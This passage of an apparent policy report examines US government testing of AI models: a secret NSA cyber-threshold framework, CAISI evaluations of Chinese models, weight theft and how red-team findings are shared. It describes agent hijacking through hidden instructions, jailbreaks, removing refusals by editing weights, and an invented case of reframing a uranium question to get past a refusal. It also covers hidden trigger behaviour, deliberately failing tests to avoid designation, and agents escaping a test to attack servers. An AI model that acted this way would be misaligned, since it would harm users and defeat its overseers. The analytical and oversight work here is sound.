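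On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban on licensing in Section 3(c) did not prevent this because the department acted under export control law. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to shut off both models worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

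Even an unspoken threat can change a company's decision. Suppose a developer expects a review to cost C, and thinks that refusing carries a probability p of a penalty that would cost L. On money alone, it should take part whenever

C < p × L.

If, for illustration, the review costs $50 million and a worldwide suspension would cost $1 billion, any probability of suspension above 5% justifies the review. A company that has just watched a rival lose access to its customers for 18 days will probably not assume that probability is zero.

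Others can also come to judge a company by whether it participates. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with many members will tend to become "de facto standards of care", and that firms outside them will face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. Customers, or a plaintiff's lawyer after an attack, might ask why a supplier had skipped the review. Large developers can handle these pressures more easily because they already have security teams and contacts in government, while a smaller firm may not even know when the framework applies to it.

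The government's leverage over developers is limited because its agencies need the models. The NSA kept its access to Anthropic's products despite the Pentagon's ban on the company, and a recently departed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ending the Mythos tests would have been "unilateral disarmament". The June export order cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 for a time. Courts can also intervene, as when a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. A leading developer that refused a review would therefore have some bargaining power, though a small one would have very little.

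### The case for secrecy

Attackers could use a published hacking test to choose the best model and measure their progress in improving it. If the tasks contained flaws that only the NSA knew about, publication would also reveal those flaws and perhaps how the agency's own hackers work.

Publishing the tasks would also spoil the measurement, because developers could train models on them. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could even train a model to fail those particular tasks. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder still, because the developer can't aim for a score just below it.

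These arguments apply with very different strength to the different parts of the scheme.

| Part of the scheme | Status | What publication would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Classified | Attack methods, and answers to train on |
| Threshold | Classified | The score a developer must stay below |
| Designations and results | None public | Which models make the best weapons |
| Framework | Unclassified, unpublished | Deadlines, duties and protections |
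| Criteria for trusted partners | None public | Who can qualify for early access |

Keeping the tasks secret is easy to defend. Keeping the threshold secret stops companies from gaming it, but also from planning around it. No one has explained how publishing the framework or the partner criteria would help a hacker. Semafor reports that the White House did not respond when asked why it was keeping the framework private.

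### The case against secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. The order requires consultation, but the officials consulted don't have to agree.

Such mistakes could be common. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and a model is covered if it succeeds on at least 24. A model with a long-run success rate of 50% would still reach 24 about 13% of the time by luck. A model with a rate of 65%, which should be covered, would miss the threshold about 20% of the time. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce both errors. An outside statistician who could see the test design could quickly check whether the NSA had used enough of them, but a developer that knows only the verdict can't.

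The NSA also uses the models, which adds to the problem. An agency that wants powerful hacking tools gains from seeing them early and has little reason to tell the public how well they work. Its judgements may still be honest, and its experience with real operations is a good reason to involve it. But its dual role makes an outside check more valuable, especially now that CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

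Because the criteria are secret, the government could also expand or narrow its review without public notice or consultation, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out. Ropes & Gray expects that foreign governments may object if developers in their countries submit models to an American intelligence agency.

#### The senators' letter

On 3 August, the day the White House declared the framework complete, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that some interventions might be justified but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for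 doing so, the role of independent experts and how a company could appeal. The senators also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

The senators' main argument was that customers may choose a Chinese model if they fear that Washington may suddenly switch off an American one. In the letter, they cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, since a share price can rise for many reasons and reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. The general argument is more persuasive, because businesses do avoid suppliers they can't rely on, but it counts more against sudden and unexplained restrictions than against a secret set of test questions.

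#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal offices on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued them in the federal court in Washington. In a separate motion, it asked the court to order them to process the request faster while the case continued (Protect Democracy, 2026).

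Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds from the records it seeks. The group argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and that a company refused early access can't find out whether the reason was security or favouritism. It wants the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each may be subject to the same hidden rules.

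The complaint also contrasts the government's review with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Those evaluators can't know whether the government's review checks for the same failure.

Some of the complaint's claims go beyond the evidence. It describes the executive branch as deciding which models companies may release, but there is no public case of officials blocking a model under the framework. The suspension it cites resulted from export controls and came seven weeks before the framework was complete. The narrower claim, that the public can't tell how the framework works, is true.

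A Semafor columnist criticised the secrecy, noting that the testing methods for drug approval and car safety are public, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet. That is possible, since little is known to have happened under the programme, and publishing the framework would be a simple way to check.

### Remedies and what they cost

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards, with cleared officials still making the final decision. This would lengthen the review and provide only partial independence. The centres would be independent of the companies, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was poor. A fixed term and a duty to report to Congress would help.

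The federation's second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid or maintains widely used software could then see whether it qualified. Attackers could also work out which kinds of organisation hold the most powerful models, and would have good reason to target them. Publishing the criteria without the list of partners would reduce this risk. Rejected applicants would have firmer grounds for complaint, which is part of the purpose, though handling the complaints would take officials' time.

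An appeal process, which the senators asked about, would let a developer present technical evidence against a designation. Some of the developer's staff would need clearances and access to the tasks to answer the NSA's case properly, and each person who sees the tasks makes a leak more likely. A dispute could also take up much of the 30 days.

The senators' larger remedy is a law setting the standard of review, the deadlines and the right of appeal, which a new president couldn't revoke alone. The Gottheimer bill would do some of this but would keep the NSA as the reviewer. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), relies instead on licensed independent organisations to assess whether the largest developers adequately manage catastrophic risks, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. These organisations would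 review a company's policies and its handling of risk, so the government would still need a technical test of how well a model can hack. Legislation is also slow, and a threshold written into a statute could be out of date within months. Congress could avoid that by legislating the procedure and letting the testers set the threshold.

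## Tests of models made in rival states, and the theft of models

The US government can't keep Chinese models off the market, but it tests them to learn how advanced China's AI is and to look for weak security or politically slanted answers. The results also help agencies and companies decide whether to use the models.

Chinese developers often release models without publishing safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine of those results were out by launch, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The companies may have done other tests without publishing the results.

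### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST announced a major one on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, both public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

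The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

CAISI tested security in two ways. The first was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed login credentials to the attacker. Because these attacks harm the model's own user, the finding matters most to companies thinking of adopting DeepSeek.

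The second test measured compliance with openly malicious requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Like FORTRESS, this test measures safeguards rather than uplift.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Such results can depend heavily on the language of the question. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese but only 7% when they asked in English.

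Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. A model trained to misbehave only when given a certain trigger looks normal to testers who don't use that trigger, so good results on ordinary tests can't rule out such behaviour. CAISI did not report a hidden trigger in its published findings on DeepSeek.

### Objections to the method

CAISI had a conflict of interest in this evaluation. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A tester under that pressure could choose benchmarks on which the rival's models do badly.

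CAISI's evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly answers this. CAISI (2026) said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test, to check that it was running the model properly. And it published a result in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. These steps make it less likely that CAISI skewed the results, though an agency can still favour one side when it decides what to measure.

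One of the cyber tests was also flawed. CAISI later found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, by looking up the answer online. It found none for the two DeepSeek models it checked. Even if each instance counted as a whole task, the three would add only 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. The published scores were 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for DeepSeek V3.1, so cheating can't explain most of the difference.

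The hijacking result is harder to interpret because the announcement gives a ratio without the underlying rates. A rise from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold, but a company might tolerate the first and would not tolerate the second.

### The evaluations of 2026

For V4 Pro, CAISI estimated how far China was behind by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

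p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models only two months old. The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public problems in training, or the public test may be too easy to separate strong models.

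The table gives CAISI's main comparisons for four Chinese models.

| Model | Published | CAISI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks for agents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best US models in cyber |

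GLM-5.2 comes from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed security results than the DeepSeek evaluation. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones. The second test was necessary because developers can train a model to resist known attacks, which is why CAISI has argued that security tests have to keep changing. The twelvefold figure for DeepSeek in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

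GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not grade those answers for accuracy, so they could have been wrong.

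CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, where the developers couldn't watch the tests. But the results may differ from what customers get through the developers' own services. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their public classifiers switched on, while the downloaded models presumably had none. The comparison fairly represents what an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 would face, but it reflects how the companies distribute their models as well as how they train them.

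An attacker could also remove a downloaded model's refusals by altering its weights, a technique known as abliteration, but CAISI tested only the original versions. It therefore called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI and UK AISI published a joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's summer 2026 model, on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never reached the last stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Small gaps on this benchmark mean little, since CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its first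 July report and 24% in its second.

Hsiao described a June order to stop publishing, but both July reports appeared after it, so the order may not have covered Chinese models at first. Publication then seems to have stopped altogether. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported in November that the centre had released no regular assessments since August.

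### What agencies and companies should do

A Homeland Security order bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their committees had found that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor had built its main model on a Moonshot model.

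CAISI's results don't clearly support treating all these models alike, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than other Chinese models. The better argument for a broad ban is that ordinary tests may miss hidden behaviour, a concern raised by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee. But a ban would also deprive defenders of useful models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate because it couldn't rely on an American one, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

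### The open-weight gap in cyber

In July 2026, UK AISI examined how long open models, which anyone can download, take to match the cyber skills of the best closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its cyber ranges and on 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task. AISI concluded that the two models performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

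The gap of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on the narrow tasks and nearly 7 months behind on The Last Ones. V4 Pro was 5 months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and had not been among the strongest cyber models. UK AISI considers results from cyber ranges such as The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

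The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Attackers may also pay much less. UK AISI put the cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

UK AISI warned that it had tested only cyber skills and that readers should not infer anything about other capabilities. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support this warning, since the model was about four months behind in cyber and six overall. A lag in hacking is even less informative about biology, where neither institute has published a comparable figure.

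UK AISI also declined to predict whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind, an equivalent would have appeared between August and November. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee doesn't name the developer in its foreword, and American developers compete with Zhipu, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

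Later evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the general gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricted access to chips. The same month, the Israeli security firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The result suggests that a cheap model with good tools can be enough for some attacks, but it doesn't show that China leads in cyber, because the firm ran the models inside its own attack software and included none from Anthropic.

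### Theft

A state that steals a closed model's weights can use and modify the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. Removing the safeguards is cheap. The House committees put the computing cost for Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars. The developer also loses its ability to intervene, because the state can run the model without an account. When Anthropic caught Chinese state hackers using Claude in 2025, it closed their accounts and warned the victims, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

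Theft therefore changes what a test should cover. Results on refusals and filters become irrelevant, and only the model's raw ability and the developer's security matter. Suppose a product's safeguards withhold a share s of the model's dangerous help from a hostile state, and the state has a probability q of stealing the weights. The share of that help it can expect to get is

q + (1 − q)(1 − s).

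With invented values of 90% for s and 20% for q, the share is 28%. Improving the safeguards until they withhold 99% lowers it only to about 21%. Cutting the chance of theft to 2% instead lowers it to about 12%. Better safeguards alone can't lower the share below q, the chance of theft.

Protecting the weights doesn't prevent every kind of copying. The House committees say federal investigators found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, then trained their own models on them. China denies extracting American capabilities, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A model trained this way usually reproduces only some of the original's abilities, whereas stolen weights provide all of them.

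#### RAND's security levels and the December 2026 report

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights pairs its five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level would probably stop an attack of the matching category. SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, but stopping leading state hacking groups takes SL4, and stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states takes SL5.

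On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah.

*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a Hindustan Times article by Gupta, quotes one named expert who supports the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

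In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. This admission is better evidence than the unnamed sources because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, though it does have a reason to say that its rivals are no better. The exact level of protection remains uncertain because the assessments are not public.

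Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. These steps could slow research, so each company has a reason to wait for its competitors to act first. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should be required to do more. Rosen also wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

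If state hackers can get past level 3 protection, defenders can't count on the months of preparation that UK AISI describes. Defenders have that time only if a rival must wait for open developers to catch up. A state that stole the weights of a leading American model would have the model's full abilities at once, perhaps before the developer had released it.

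## Who sees the findings

Governments and developers limit who reads a red team's findings because the best reports describe which dangerous tasks a model can do and how to get it to do them. A thief could save months of work by stealing these reports. Several rules apply at once, and each withholds different information, so the people who have to fix a fault or judge a model's safety often get only part of what the tester learned.

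### One finding and its readers

Suppose a specialist from an American weapons laboratory, on loan through the TRAINS Taskforce, tests an unreleased model on a secure government system. The model refuses to answer a question about enriching uranium. When the specialist reframes it as a plant maintenance problem, the model answers and correctly describes a secret step.

This invented finding has four parts that can be shared separately: the wording that got past the refusal, the model's answer, the specialist's verdict that the answer is right, and the number of attempts it took.

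| Reader | What probably reaches them | What is missing | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | The whole session | How the developer trained the model | Trade secrecy, contract |
| The tester's agency | The full record, for those who work on it | Little | Need to know |
| The developer's cleared staff | The conversation and the verdict | Secrets the verdict rests on | Need to know |
| Its uncleared engineers | The wording, and a general description | The answer and the verdict | Restricted Data |
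| Other developers | A warning, if the first developer agrees | Details of the first model | Trade secrecy, contract |
| Allied governments | What an agreement allows | Often the nuclear details | Atomic Energy Act, classification |
| Legislators | A closed briefing, if they get one | Usually the raw record | Classification |
| The public | A sentence or two | Almost everything | All of these, plus the developer's own policy |

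The verdict is the most sensitive part, because confirming a secret gives it away. The specialist therefore can't send the company a graded transcript.

The developer's employees can read the full record only if they have a clearance that covers nuclear information, a need to know and a secure room. Any classified information they copy into their notes stays classified, so they can't enter it in the company's bug tracker or explain it to a colleague without clearance. The employees with clearances may not be the ones who train the model.

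Officials can get round this by writing a version without the secrets, as the NNSA did with its list of risk indicators for Anthropic. In the invented case, the wording trick contains no weapons information and could probably go to the engineers quickly. They could train the model to resist the trick and test the fix on harmless substitutes, but the specialist would have to run the original test again because the engineers couldn't use the original question.

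The Trade Secrets Act also protects the company from its competitors by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose the company's confidential business information without legal authority. An official who learned of the trick while testing one company's model may therefore need that company's consent to warn another company, even if both models have the same fault.

Allied governments' access to the findings depends on what the United States has agreed to share. The Atomic Energy Act lets officials pass nuclear weapons information to another country only under a formal agreement, and Britain has had a broad one since 1958. For other secrets, the agency that classified the information generally decides which countries may see it. Sharing is easier when it involves no American company's secrets, which may have helped CAISI and UK AISI publish a joint assessment of the Chinese model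 Kimi K3.

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. In practice, the executive branch decides much of what members see, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to tell them when a model crosses the classified cyber threshold. A member who hears of a finding in a closed session can't easily use it in a public debate.

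The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts classified information, trade secrets, and information that another law keeps secret. Most red-teaming findings would fall under at least one of those exemptions. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the cyber framework avoids part of this obstacle by leaving out the classified benchmark. An agency can also leave findings unpublished, as NIST did with those from the 2024 Arlington exercise.

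### What system cards leave out

Most of what the public learns about a test comes from the developer's system card. Developers usually leave out the exact prompts, the dangerous parts of the answers and anything that would help someone repeat the elicitation. For biology and chemistry, they do this mostly because of their own policies on dangerous information, not because a secrecy law requires it.

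California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets large developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But a developer that writes only a short summary has little to redact, so it doesn't have to explain much.

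In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says that it doesn't publish the results of the NNSA's nuclear risk tests, but that they help it design safeguards. Readers have to take this on trust. Anthropic says the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, so it also has to take the results partly on trust.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." This is alarming but hard to check, because "significantly" could mean a 20% gain or a fivefold one, and the phrase gives no baseline. A specialist could judge from the card's harmless stand-in tasks that the model is good at biology, but not how much time it would save a weapons programme.

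Governments also publish conclusions without the technical details. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other offices gave their "current assessment" that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to some encryption now in use. They didn't name any algorithms or estimate how much computing an attack would take.

Developers and agencies could add the number of participants, the comparison group, the number of attempts per task and the width of the confidence interval to such passages without helping an attacker, because none of these details explains how to carry out an attack. A company could also state in its card whether the government testers agreed with its conclusion, and whether it left out a result by choice or because the law required it. Readers would then know not to blame the company for omissions the law required, and could ask it to explain the others.

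### Sharing between developers

The main channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that ran the nuclear workshops in Vienna. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to advanced AI. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that may work on several companies' models; threats, such as a group trying to misuse or tamper with a model; and capabilities of concern, meaning signs that a model can now help with large-scale harm. Because the channel is private, a company can share more than it would publish in a system card. Limiting the subject matter reduces the risk that competition authorities will object to rivals exchanging information.

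In the invented uranium case, the first company could tell the others that presenting a request as a maintenance problem gets past refusals, and they could try this on their own models the same day. But only the NNSA could judge whether their models' answers were correct, so each of them would need its own classified test to learn how serious the fault was.

Companies have mixed incentives to report. A warning somewhat embarrasses the sender and helps its competitors, but a disaster caused with one company's model would probably bring regulation on all of them. Fixing only its own model also gives the sender less protection if attackers can switch to a more compliant one, as the FORTRESS results showed.

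The Forum can't solve that problem by itself. Its agreement is voluntary, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum when members signed it. Members also can't report what they don't know, so if a government tester gives a company only a general warning, the other members will get something at least as vague.

### The halt at the American centre

Government assessments let outsiders check some of the developers' claims. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI, the main American source of these assessments, to stop publishing them while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies, so officials could still read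 findings that the public could not.

The article, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, describes a struggle over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Analysts told the newspaper that a civilian agency could share findings with the public and other researchers, and that this was unlikely to continue if the security agencies had more control.

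Officials apparently meant the halt to last only while they put the order into effect. The White House said that the voluntary framework was finished by the start of August, so at least part of the reason for the halt no longer applied. Yet apart from two July reports on Chinese models, the centre's regular assessments did not resume. AP reported that Congress began asking in August why they had stopped.

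The AP account, published on 8 November, also says the office has lacked stable leadership. The White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and AP doesn't say which office it was or what the staff were asked to report. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

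Some people see an advantage in the arrangement, because closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. A small office inside NIST has little power to settle a dispute with the NSA or the national cyber director, but the White House can tell all of them to cooperate. The White House also draws up the president's budget request, and the centre has only $10 million a year.

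Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Informal reporting makes this harder to detect, because a remark in a meeting may leave no record of who asked for a change. The halt on publication makes it harder still, because outsiders cannot compare the testers' draft with the final version.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding or that the centre has received more money. As a precaution, the testers could file a dated copy of each report with the Commerce Department's inspector general before the White House sees it. The report could stay secret, and an investigator could later check whether anyone had changed it.

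The companies have offered to let outside evaluators in, but AP notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if companies arrange their own. One answer is that a government tester can know secrets that a private one can't, though this is less useful to the public if the government tester publishes nothing.

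### The encryption warning of December 2026

The best public example of how findings reach outsiders involves encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and government secrets unreadable to others. Two sets of discoveries became public in the same week by very different routes.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the newest encryption standards. The attack would need a powerful quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company first showed its results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. It then published them so that anyone could check the work.

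On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. These discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But in a joint statement with two other offices the same day, the agency denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

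*US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (The National, 2026) reports that Reuters couldn't reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the joint statement denies only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Both statements would be consistent with an attack that took a year of computing to break one message, or with one that worked at once but only on a rarely used system. A bank's security staff would respond very differently to those two attacks, and neither statement helps them decide which is closer to the truth.

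#### What was withheld, and who was briefed

The NSA did not say which systems were affected or what the discoveries were, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told her that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare".

The Chinese news site ifeng, summarising a Financial Times report, says the NSA told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the breakthrough. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, said it was new, valid and different from Anthropic's published work, and that it concerned other algorithms in current use. He didn't consider the threat imminent. Two people familiar with the disclosures said that RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects many websites, banks and email services, had not been broken.

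Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also received briefings. They joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a public statement supporting a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," and said he couldn't yet give all the details. Technology companies have since asked the government to say more to calm the alarm.

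The secrecy may extend inside the companies that made the discoveries. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays reports by The New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with further work going to a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. In November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already warned staff not to use internal AI systems without permission on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption.

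None of these accounts says that red-teaming produced the discoveries. The discoveries could have come from ordinary mathematical research, which both companies do with their models. The case is therefore evidence about how a dangerous finding reaches other people, but not about how well tests find dangerous abilities.

#### What defenders could still do

Organisations could act without knowing the secret. In guidance meant mainly for national-security systems and their contractors, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it doesn't approve for government use, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA doesn't call these methods broken in the guidance. It suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet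 possible.

Companies were also speeding up their plans. Cloudflare moved its target for switching entirely to post-quantum methods from 2029 to the end of 2027, according to Cornelißen. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, added a post-quantum key exchange to its existing one. An attacker who has recorded traffic must break both exchanges to read it, which is especially useful when defenders don't know which method is weak.

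A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why speed matters. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to new encryption and z the years until an attack becomes practical. Some of the data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z.

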